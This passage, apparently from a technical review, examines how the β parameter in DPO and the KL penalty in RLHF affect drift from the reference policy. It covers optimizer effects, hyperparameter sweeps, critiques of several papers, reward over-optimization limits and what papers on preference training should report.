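| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.521 and 0.522 | 0.81 and 0.28 | 2.9 | 4 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.583 and 0.585 | 0.085 and 0.008 | 10 | 4 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.662 and 0.659 | 0.72 and 0.12 | 6.2 | 9 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.661 and 0.659 | 4.06 and 1.33 | 3.1 | 9 |

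The smaller β led to more drift every time, as the prior reading predicts, but the ratios don't follow a consistent law. The denominator of the HelpSteer3 ratio is also a divergence close to zero, where sampling error affects the ratio most.

Runs that start with equal updates can still have different losses during training. In the simplified equation, βΔ initially grows faster in the run with the larger β. Kruzhilov expects the smaller-β run to catch up as the larger-β run's gradient shrinks. This happened in the first three comparisons, but on HH-RLHF the validation losses differed by up to 0.03 during training.

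The UltraFeedback model that had drifted further, trained with β = 0.01, also performed worse. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.6%, compared with 62.4% for the β = 0.02 model, with Qwen2.5-14B as the judge. A developer could not have predicted this from the two loss curves.

This pair of runs comes close to the test of halving β and retuning the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate restored the size of the first update and matched the loss but produced a different model, so β can't be only a step size. However, Kruzhilov tried only one learning rate for each β in this comparison, and a lower one might have given the β = 0.01 run the same divergence as the other run. It's unclear whether β = 0.01 was itself a bad choice or whether that run diverged too far.

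### Dividing the loss by β

To separate the two factors, Kruzhilov divides the DPO loss by β and subtracts a constant so that it starts at zero:

(1/β) · log((1 + e^(−βΔ))/2).

This normalized loss has the same optimum as DPO for any positive β, because dividing a loss by a positive constant doesn't move its minimum. The slope is −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −0.5 for every β. Under the same stopping rule, Δ ends at (1/β) · log((1 − t)/t), so a smaller β always allows more movement, with no dead zone or peak.

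With SGD, the normalized loss gives the same updates as DPO if its learning rate is β times DPO's. On UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov trained with the normalized loss at a learning rate of 0.00001 for both β = 0.01 and β = 0.02. The win rates were 49.4% and 63.4%, close to those of the corresponding DPO runs. In an eight-seed comparison on HelpSteer3, the two losses did not differ significantly. These results match the algebra. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that the normalized loss is better than well-tuned DPO. The advantage of normalizing is that changing β no longer changes the size of the first update.

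The normalized loss is also easier to compare across values of β, at least as a measure of movement. In single three-pass runs on UltraFeedback, it ended at −17.5 for β = 0.01 and −9.0 for β = 0.02, while the ordinary losses were nearly identical. A lower value doesn't mean a better model, though, since β = 0.01 had the lower win rate in the longer runs.

As β approaches zero, the normalized loss approaches −Δ/2. Its slope is then constant, so training keeps pushing every pair apart however wide the gap already is, and only the learning rate, the length of training and the network's limits restrict how far the policy moves. On HelpSteer3, training at β = 0 was less stable than at any positive value Kruzhilov tried. With ordinary DPO, by contrast, the slope vanishes as β approaches zero and the policy stays at the reference.

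### How AdamW changes the picture

Most of this evidence comes from SGD, but language-model developers commonly use AdamW. AdamW divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size, so if β multiplies every gradient by the same number, that number cancels.

The cancellation fails when gradients are so small that a constant in the denominator, usually 10⁻⁸, dominates. Kruzhilov estimates that, at the start of training, half of the update is lost at β = 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and at β = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on HH-RLHF. These thresholds fall as gradients grow. In experiments with AdamW on UltraFeedback, models with β of 10⁻⁶ or less stayed close to the reference policy, while one with β = 10⁻³ clearly learned. DPO's usual range of 0.01 to 0.5 is far above these thresholds, so in typical runs β hardly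 affects the size of the first updates.

That leaves the fading factor, σ(−βΔ), which AdamW may also weaken. If the factor shrinks for all pairs together, AdamW partly compensates by scaling the updates back up. But it can't undo differences between pairs, so pairs the model already separates widely still get less weight than the others. Under AdamW, then, β mostly determines how soon a pair loses influence relative to the rest.

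The cancellation also doesn't apply to methods that vary β within a batch. In SP²DPO, a pair with β = 0.3 starts with ten times the slope of a pair with β = 0.03. AdamW removes a factor that all pairs share, but not this difference, so the clearer pairs, which have higher β, still contribute more to the updates early in training.

Kruzhilov's experiments have other limits. The models had at most about 4 billion parameters, and training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. Most results average four or five seeds, but several points in the HelpSteer3 sweep have only one or two. That sweep also used a single learning rate, so it doesn't test whether the peak moves with the learning rate as the formulas predict.

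### Lower β, until the model breaks

Earlier work treated β as the strength of the KL constraint and looked for its best value. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback. The table gives both models' length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores and how often the Mistral model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

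| β | Mistral-7B score | Tulu-2-7B score | Mistral-7B ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate output | 70.4% |

Lowering β below the usual 0.1 helped both models at first, then hurt them. Ranking accuracy kept rising even as the Mistral model's answers got worse. Liu and colleagues traced part of the damage to a few tokens whose probabilities changed very sharply. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, and models with a small β wrote longer answers.

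All these values of β are above the peak in Kruzhilov's sweep, in the range where lowering β increases drift. The results therefore fit the prior reading, but they can't separate it from the effects of training. Liu and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint by its validation loss, so training length could differ between values of β.

In a second experiment, which bears more directly on the idea of a prior, Liu and colleagues replaced the reference policy with a stronger model while training the same starting model. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, the trained Mistral model's best score was 20.3, at β = 1. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an even stronger model from a different family, its best score was 15.4, at β = 0.01. Someone weighting a prior would likewise give a suitable reference more weight and an unsuitable one less.

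When the reference and the starting model differ, however, Δ isn't zero at the start of training. If the reference favors the chosen response by 30 more than the starting model does, Δ is −30, and σ(−βΔ) is almost 1 at β = 1 but 0.57 at β = 0.01. If the reference favors it by 30 less, σ(−βΔ) is almost 0 at β = 1 and 0.43 at β = 0.01. A high β therefore concentrates early training on pairs where the starting model favors the chosen response less than the reference does. This selection of pairs could explain part of the benefit of β = 1.

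### Stability against peak performance

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter math model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions written by a stronger model. They varied β but kept β times the learning rate the same in every run, to try to hold the step size constant.

| β | Learning rate | Best accuracy on MATH-500 | Later training |
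|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 80.9% | collapse |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 80.3% | stable |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 78.3% | stable |

They conclude that a higher β makes training more stable but limits the best accuracy a model can reach. This agrees with the expected effect of the fading factor, since training with a low β keeps pushing pairs apart long after it would have stopped with a high β.

However, Xu, Peng and colleagues used AdamW and report that the first updates were of similar size. This is hard to reconcile with Kruzhilov's analysis, by which AdamW should have canceled β, leaving the first run with updates a hundred times as large as the third run's. If Kruzhilov's analysis applies, the learning rate alone could explain both the collapse at β = 0.001 and the lower accuracy at β = 0.1, which would then be due to the model having barely moved.

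REDI (Reinforcement Distillation) removes β and the reference policy. It raises the average log-probability per token of correct solutions and lowers that of incorrect ones. The symmetric version, which weights the two equally, matches the limit of SimPO as β approaches zero. It performed about as well as carefully tuned DPO, but large learning rates often made it collapse. Giving incorrect solutions less weight improved both stability and accuracy. REDI has no β to make the gradient fade, so the learning rate and this weight had to keep the model from changing too much.

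### Crossing β with the learning rate

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied β and the learning rate together. They used AdamW to train Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained every size at nine settings, combining β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 with learning rates of 1×10⁻⁶, 2×10⁻⁶ and 4×10⁻⁶, and trained some sizes at additional settings.

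For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst of 16 settings differed by about 295 points in Elo, a rating based on pairwise comparisons, so the best model would be expected to win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. That gap is larger than DPO's 176-point gain over the model before preference training, and the worst settings left the model with a lower rating than it had before that training.

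Validation loss predicted these differences poorly. Across sizes, its rank correlation with average performance on eleven benchmarks was only 0.14. On the chat benchmarks, the 0.6-billion-parameter model with the lowest loss performed worst among models of its size. This is partly because losses at different β aren't comparable, so Mahadik and colleagues also ranked learning rates separately within each β. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlations were −0.67, 0.33, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.67. Even with β fixed, a lower loss didn't reliably mean a better model, although each comparison had only a few learning rates.

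Their main dataset was Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the preference data for OLMo 3, but they also repeated the nine-setting grid on UltraFeedback. For each dataset, the table gives the learning rate (in millionths) and β that did best across all eleven benchmarks. Regret measures the loss from using Dolci's best setting on UltraFeedback, on a scale from 0 (the best of the nine settings) to 1 (the worst).

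| Model size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 2, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on Dolci was the worst on UltraFeedback. The best β found depends on the dataset and hardly on the model, which is consistent with the confidence reading, where β is a property of the labels. But every value of β in the table is at the edge of the grid, so the true optimum could lie further out.

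Training length also changed with the dataset. A Dolci run lasted 2,031 steps and an UltraFeedback run 469. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate times the number of steps was about 0.0020 on Dolci and 0.0019 on UltraFeedback, so the higher rate may have made up for the shorter run. The smaller models don't show this match, and the best rate on UltraFeedback was the highest one available. The shorter run also wouldn't explain why the best β rose. Training on a subset of Dolci with as many pairs as UltraFeedback would separate the effect of the data from that of the number of steps.

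The grid can't show whether β controlled drift, because Mahadik and colleagues evaluated the models by loss and benchmark scores rather than KL divergence. They also trained each setting with only one seed.

### What the loss leaves out

The DPO loss has no term for drift and doesn't constrain the probabilities of uncompared responses. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that applies the KL penalty to text the policy generates. In the paper's example, a policy has zero DPO loss at every β, although 90% of its output is an uncompared response that the reference policy never produces. Its KL divergence from the reference is infinite, so PPO would rule it out at any positive KL penalty weight λ.

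They also trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. For one response that the preference data didn't cover, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probabilities of such responses low.

### A sweep that would tell the readings apart

The two readings predict different results, so a sweep that varies β, the learning rate and the length of training independently could help distinguish them. Each run would need measurements of the KL divergence on generated text, Δ on both training and held-out pairs, and the quality of the answers.

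| Comparison | If β is the strength of a prior | If β is only a step size |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training at the same β | drift levels off at a value set by β | drift continues to grow |
| Higher learning rate at the same β | same final drift, reached sooner | more drift |
| β halved and learning rate doubled, with SGD | more drift | about the same model |
| βΔ on similar pairs, across values of β | about the same | higher when β is higher |

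In Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback runs, drift from the reference depended on both β and the length of training. Between the first pass and the sixth, the KL divergence grew by about 70% at β = 0.01 and 80% at β = 0.02. The run with the smaller β stayed about three to four times as far from the reference throughout.

β acts most like a step size when it is very small and the optimizer is SGD, as on the left side of the HelpSteer3 peak. Raising β there increases drift, and raising the learning rate should have much the same effect. With AdamW and a β of 0.01 or more, β has little effect on the first updates, but a higher β usually keeps the policy closer to the reference because gradients fade sooner. A stronger prior would also keep the policy closer, but with β the actual distance still depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

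The full sweep would take a lot of compute. Mahadik and colleagues used about 11,800 hours on H100 GPUs for training and evaluation, even though they didn't systematically vary the length of training. They found that benchmark rankings after 30% of training correlated with the final rankings at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size, so short runs could be used to eliminate poor settings. But short runs can't replace long ones for measuring drift. A checkpoint saved partway through a long run also isn't equivalent to a complete short run, because the learning rate hasn't yet decayed.

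A smaller experiment could still settle much of the question. Using the normalized loss and SGD, it would test four values of β, three learning rates and three training lengths, which takes 36 runs per seed. An experimenter could then compare models that have the same KL divergence but were trained with different values of β. If their answers were equally good, β would matter mainly through the amount of drift, and a developer could get the same result by adjusting the learning rate or stopping earlier. If the quality of their answers still differed, β would also be affecting which pairs the model learns from.

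## Research conclusions that depend on how the parameters are read

Two researchers with the same measurements can reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about what β does. Suppose a model gets worse at logic puzzles as β rises. A researcher who thinks a higher β keeps the model closer to the reference policy might attribute the decline to too little preference training, while one who thinks it pushes the model harder would attribute it to too much.

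### Two opposite accounts of a larger β

Sources disagree about the effect of raising β. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for users of a commercial fine-tuning service, recommends starting at β = 0.1 and calls higher values "more conservative". Huang et al. likewise write that a smaller β permits more drift. But according to the documentation of EasyDeL, an open-source training library, higher values make training "focus more on preference matching". He et al. associate a larger β with stronger updates. *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) warns that a high β causes "excessive drift from the reference policy".

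The formulas help explain the confusion. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that β appears in both the usual RLHF objective and the DPO loss. In the RLHF objective, a larger β clearly penalizes drift more. The DPO loss has no KL term, so β looks like a weight on the preferences, but a larger β still means a smaller gap at the optimum.

The reversed account can be correct early in a run with SGD, when a larger β makes the updates larger. AdamW normally cancels this effect but adjusts too slowly to cancel a sudden change in β. Chai's method, DualLoop-DPO, temporarily raises β on batches where the model is uncertain. Under AdamW, a batch with twice the usual β would have nearly twice the usual influence on the next update.

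DualLoop-DPO also has a slower loop that adjusts β according to the measured KL divergence. If this loop lowers β when drift is high, as Chai's account suggests it should, it could weaken the next few updates but also give the policy a more distant optimum to move towards.

Researchers sometimes use the reversed account to explain a difference that may not exist. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, to recognize questions with the same meaning. Accuracy was 89.72% at β = 0.1, 89.75% at 0.2 and 89.69% at 0.5. They suggest that the largest value did slightly worse because its updates were too aggressive. But the best and worst results differ by about 24 questions out of 40,430, which chance could easily produce. The loss printed in the paper also has no reference policy,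 so β in that formula couldn't keep the model close to one.

### A sweep of "alignment pressure"

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) treats a larger β as more "alignment pressure" and concludes that too much of it can damage a model's reasoning. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from a fresh copy of the model and lasted 200 steps, with four preference pairs per step. The optimizer was AdamW, with the same learning rate throughout.

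Fourteen short tests covered logic, arithmetic, formatting, negation and resistance to false statements. Each test score is the difference in average log-probability per token between a correct and an incorrect answer, so a positive score means the model favors the correct one. Pollanen also recorded the "preference margin" on the training data at the end of each run. These are some of the results for Mistral-7B, with a last column that assumes the recorded margin is βΔ:

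| β | Logic score | Recorded margin | Δ if the margin includes β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 1.4 | 2,800 |
| 0.002 | −0.64 | 3.8 | 1,900 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | 7.3 | 913 |
| 0.01 | +0.04 | 5.3 | 530 |
| 0.02 | −0.02 | 5.0 | 250 |
| 0.1 | −0.38 | 8.3 | 83 |

The logic score was positive only at 0.008, 0.01 and 0.012. Pollanen compares this narrow band to a phase transition, like water freezing. LLaMA-2-7B's logic score stayed negative, and Qwen-1.5-7B's changed smoothly. Across the 13 LLaMA-2-7B runs, the correlation between preference margin and logic score was −0.91. Pollanen concludes that developers who choose the model with the largest margin may choose one that reasons badly.

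That conclusion depends partly on whether the margin includes β, which Pollanen doesn't specify. Hugging Face's widely used trainer multiplies log-ratios by β before recording them, so its margins are βΔ. If Pollanen's margins are also βΔ, the recorded margin tends to rise with β while the policy's actual movement, Δ, falls from 2,800 to 83. The models under the most "pressure" would then have moved the least on these pairs.

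Dividing the margins by β also reverses the correlations for Mistral-7B, the model whose margins Pollanen tabulates:

| Test | Correlation with the recorded margin | Correlation after dividing the margin by β |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.27 | −0.61 |
| Formatting | −0.70 | +0.65 |
| Negation | −0.64 | +0.58 |

A few runs at low β strongly affect the last column, so its exact figures mean little. But the change of sign shows that a correlation across different values of β depends on whether the margin includes β. The −0.91 correlation for LLaMA-2-7B could change in the same way. A correlation among runs with the same β wouldn't have this problem.

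Both interpretations of the margin have difficulties. If it includes β, a Δ of 2,800 is very large, at more than 9 per token for a 300-token response. If it doesn't, Δ rose from 1.4 to 5.3 as β went from 0.0005 to 0.01. That is hard to reconcile with Kruzhilov's analysis, in which AdamW should make early movement nearly independent of β in this range. So short training alone doesn't easily justify reading β as pressure here. Measuring KL divergence directly would have shown which models drifted furthest.

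Pollanen also uses both accounts of β. In the setup, a larger β means a weaker pull towards the reference policy, but a later hypothesis is that the KL term may dominate and "constrain updates" when β is above 0.01.

The narrow band of positive logic scores is also uncertain because the main sweep used only one random seed per β. Across five seeds at β = 0.006, logic scores had a standard deviation of about 0.13, nearly as large as the highest score in the band. In a separate five-seed test at β = 0.01, resistance to false statements averaged −0.75, whereas the main sweep's single run scored +1.25. Pollanen acknowledges that results near the band vary with the seed. The paper also describes logic as "strongly negative" at β = 0.02, where accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems peaked, but the score in the table is −0.02.

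A further experiment tested whether a model's history matters. One group of Mistral-7B models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. The other trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. With five seeds in each group, the average scores were:

| Test | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Formatting | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to false statements | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

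Pollanen attributes the lower scores to the period at higher β. But the second group also trained for twice as long, and no group trained for all 400 steps at β = 0.01. Longer training could therefore explain the damage, whatever effect β has. *Capability Traps in DPO*, which describes a very similar experiment, reports lasting damage to math and formatting, so formatting is the ability damaged in both accounts.

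Some findings don't depend on the direction of β. The same final β can produce different models, as we would expect if training stops before the optimum, and a larger preference margin doesn't guarantee better reasoning. To attribute the decline to alignment pressure, someone would have to show that the damaged models had drifted further, or that the damage persists when drift and training length are held constant.

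### When the same β isn't the same constraint

Papers that introduce a new training method often compare it with DPO at a shared β, such as 0.1. This comparison is unfair because β does not measure the strength of the prior in every loss. SimPO, IPO and the geometric loss each use their coefficient differently. At the same nominal value, the model may drift much further under one method than under another, and the extra drift could account for the difference in scores.

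Matching the losses doesn't solve the problem either. Kruzhilov's two matched-loss UltraFeedback runs both used DPO and differed only in β and the learning rate, but their win rates were 14 points apart. If a paper had presented the runs as two different methods, that gap would have looked like an improvement of one method over the other.

Validation losses can rank models in the wrong order if each model's loss uses its own β. Suppose one model has Δ = 20 on a test pair with β = 0.002, and another has Δ = 10 with β = 0.015. Their losses are 0.67 and 0.62, so the second appears to separate the responses better, although its gap is half as large. Kruzhilov saw this reversal in experiments with AdamW. The models that had learned most aggressively had the highest validation losses when each was computed with the model's own β, but the lowest when β was set to 1 for every model.

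A better comparison would be to train each method at several values of β and plot answer quality against KL divergence from the reference model. If the new method's curve is higher, it produces better answers at the same KL divergence. If the curves coincide, the methods differ only in which point on the curve their default settings produce, and retuning β should remove the advantage.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which introduced ε-DPO, reports that adjusting β for each pair gives a better trade-off between quality and KL than loosening the penalty equally for all pairs. This is stronger evidence for the method than a higher benchmark score alone, because adjusting β for each pair can also change the model's total drift from the reference model.

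Two models with equal KL can have changed in different ways, one slightly on every prompt and the other drastically on a few. Response length also matters, since a divergence of 0.5 per token adds up to 50 over a 100-token response and 150 over a 300-token response. A method that makes answers longer can therefore look unchanged in KL per token but much more divergent in KL per response.

### When a larger gap looks like confidence

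"Confidence" can refer to at least three quantities in this research. One is how consistently annotators choose the same response. Another is σ(βΔ), the probability that DPO's implicit rewards assign to the label. The third is the probability the model gives to its own answer. Training can raise the second and third without making annotators agree more often.

The preference margin can also grow while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability falls from −40 to −60 while the rejected one's falls from −38 to −90. Δ is then 32, which looks like strong learning, even though the chosen response has become about 500 million times less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2025) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and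 colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure in which the loss falls but the policy still favors the rejected response.

*Mind the Gap* interprets a required margin as a "minimum confidence gap". It proves that a neural network can do well on standard preference losses with tiny score differences and still rank responses wrongly. It proposes a larger margin for responses that differ more, but this measures how different the two texts are, not how sure anyone was about the choice. The margin also restricts the model only if something limits the scale of the scores, because otherwise the network could meet any minimum by multiplying all its scores by a constant.

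Huang and colleagues connect preference margins with the third kind of confidence. They tested five pairs of models, each made up of a base model, trained only to continue text, and its post-trained version. They asked the models up to 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, the wrong answers that a model gave with very high probability.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained |
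|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 |

Confident errors increase by between 10 and 35 times after post-training, and chat formatting doesn't fully explain the increase. In a separate test of three model pairs, with the same plain prompts for both versions, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. The paper calls this the alignment paradox and attributes much of it to preference training, which it argues pushes margins towards infinity.

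The experiments with β suggest a smaller role for DPO. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained before its single pass of DPO. The first-token gap in the table is the difference between the raw scores of the two most likely first tokens.

| Model | First-token gap | Confident errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 3.61 | 1,615 | 47.8% |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 3.79 | 1,595 | 47.4% |
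| DPO, β = 0.1 | 3.90 | 1,630 | 47.2% |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 4.07 | 1,701 | 46.8% |

A lower β gave a larger first-token gap and more confident errors, as the prior reading predicts. But DPO changed the number of errors by between −20 and +86, whereas the base and post-trained versions of Mistral-7B differed by over 1,200. Most of that difference must come from earlier post-training or from much longer preference training. In the ten-pass experiment, DPO eventually added several hundred confident errors.

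Huang and colleagues' theorem is about Δ, the log-ratio gap between two complete responses. They argue that if the correct fact is missing from the model and Δ grows without limit, the first-token gap must too. This doesn't follow, because the model can widen Δ by making later tokens of the rejected response less likely. When annotators disagree about pairs that the network can't tell apart, the best Δ is finite anyway.

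The first-token gap also doesn't reliably track the number of confident errors. Repeating DPO on the HH-RLHF dataset produced a gap of only 3.67 but 1,718 confident errors, more than at any β in the table. Between the eighth and tenth passes over the original data, the gap grew from 4.38 to 4.51 while the number of confident errors fell. The paper also reports two different gaps, 3.61 and 3.90, for one-pass DPO with β = 0.1 and 1,630 errors, so small differences in the gap deserve little weight.

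The finding that post-trained models make many more confident errors doesn't depend on the interpretation of β. This finding matters for systems that pass only uncertain answers to a human. Testing the claim that unlimited preference margins are the main cause requires comparing models before and after each stage of post-training and measuring the KL divergence each time.

### Over-optimization and the KL budget

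Over-optimization occurs when training keeps raising a reward model's score but the quality the score is meant to measure stops improving or declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices, then optimized against the proxies. The gold reward rose at first, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then fell.

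If λ is the strength of a prior, a KL penalty should lead to a different and perhaps better policy than stopping an unpenalized run early. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold reward. They likened its effect on the gold reward to that of early stopping, but noted that the result could be sensitive to other settings. The closed form predicts the higher proxy reward, since the optimal policy has the highest proxy reward possible for its divergence, but the proxy's mistakes carry over to that policy.

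Two years later, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in quality with DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. The decline occurred across a wide range of KL divergences, often before the first pass through the data had finished. A decline within a single run can't come from a change in β, so readers of a sweep that reports only the final model from each run may blame a low β for a decline that stopping earlier would have avoided.

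These studies leave open how much drift a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified setting with normally distributed true rewards:

gain in true reward ≤ d · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here d is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain can't exceed 4d when K = 8, however much data there is, and it can't exceed about 3.8d when M = 600 and p = 1, however far the policy drifts. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in line with log(pM).

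This gives λ a meaning largely unrelated to annotator confidence. For normally distributed rewards, the optimal policy's divergence is d²/(2λ²). Setting this equal to log M, with p = 1, gives λ ≈ 0.28d for 600 comparisons and 0.20d for 300,000, so 500 times as much data would justify lowering λ by less than a third. The right λ also scales with d, so a value copied from a paper with a different reward model could be far off.

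To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and had the proxy choose the best of N, varying N to change the amount of optimization. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M. √(log M) and log M are practically tied here, though √(log M) did better in the tests for both larger proxies. The trend persisted when they added enough annotator noise to flip about a third of the labels.

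They chose the best of N sampled responses and also reweighted the samples using the closed form for KL-regularized reinforcement learning, without training any policies. The results therefore describe the optimum without any effects of learning rate or early stopping, whereas Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs included those effects. The paper also uses β for annotator noise in the theory and for 1/λ in the experiments. A larger β means less reliable labels in the theory and a weaker KL penalty in the experiments.

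### Who or what removed the variety

A small λ can cause preference collapse, where a trained model gives nearly the same answer every time, even if the annotators' preferences and the reward model's scores are both moderate. The same result can occur because annotators preferred uniform answers or because the reward model exaggerated their preferences, so a researcher might blame one of these when λ is the cause.

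Suppose 60% of annotators prefer style A to style B, the reward model has a matching reward gap of 0.41 in favor of A, and the reference policy uses A 60% of the time. After training with λ = 0.1, the model uses A 99% of the time. The closed form predicts this result, since the reward gap multiplies the odds of A by about 58. The reward model matches the annotators' votes, so B nearly disappears because of the developer's choice of λ.

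With λ = 1, the same calculation predicts that the model should use A 69% of the time. If the trained model still used it 99% of the time, λ and the reward gap couldn't explain why. The researcher should then look at the training process, such as the feedback loop that d'Aliberti and colleagues describe, in which common solutions receive more reinforcement. A reward gap of 4 instead of 0.41 would suggest that the cause is in the reward model, perhaps overfitting or a margin.

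When a model ignores a minority's preferences, the annotators may not be biased. Part of the distortion that Gölz and colleagues measure comes from pooling the votes, which can hide a minority's preferences even if every annotator answers honestly. No value of λ or β can recover the information that pooling removed. To tell whether pooling or annotator bias is responsible, a researcher would need annotator identities, ratings or response times.

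Losing variety or a minority's preferred answers affects users whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiring different annotators won't help if λ is too small, and raising λ won't help if the dataset never recorded what the minority wanted.

### What a paper should report

A paper should state its exact loss, including where β appears, whether the log-probabilities are totals or averages per token, and whether logged margins include β. For reinforcement learning, it should also give the reward normalization and the KL estimator. Readers also need the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and number of steps, because changing any of them can change the effect of a given β.

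Other measurements depend on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence a reader would need |
|---|---|
| A change in β caused an effect | KL divergence on generated text at each β, with learning rate and training length varied separately |
| One method is better than another | answer quality plotted against KL for several settings of each method |
| A model became more confident or better aligned | Δ without β, separate log-probabilities for chosen and rejected responses, and a test of the ability in question |
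| A KL penalty prevented over-optimization | an independent quality measure at equal KL, with the penalty and with early stopping |
| Annotators or a reward model reduced variety | vote shares, reward gaps, λ or β, and response frequencies before and after training |

A paper that describes β as annotator confidence should include repeated labels or another measurement of confidence that doesn't come from the model being trained. It should also show that shuffling the confidence values among pairs removes the benefit of using them.

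Pollanen recommends using at least three seeds near any apparent peak and advises against choosing β by the preference margin alone. Both recommendations hold regardless of the direction of β's effect. Pollanen also released the training scripts and the raw output of every run, so another researcher could check, without training a new model, whether the recorded margins include β.
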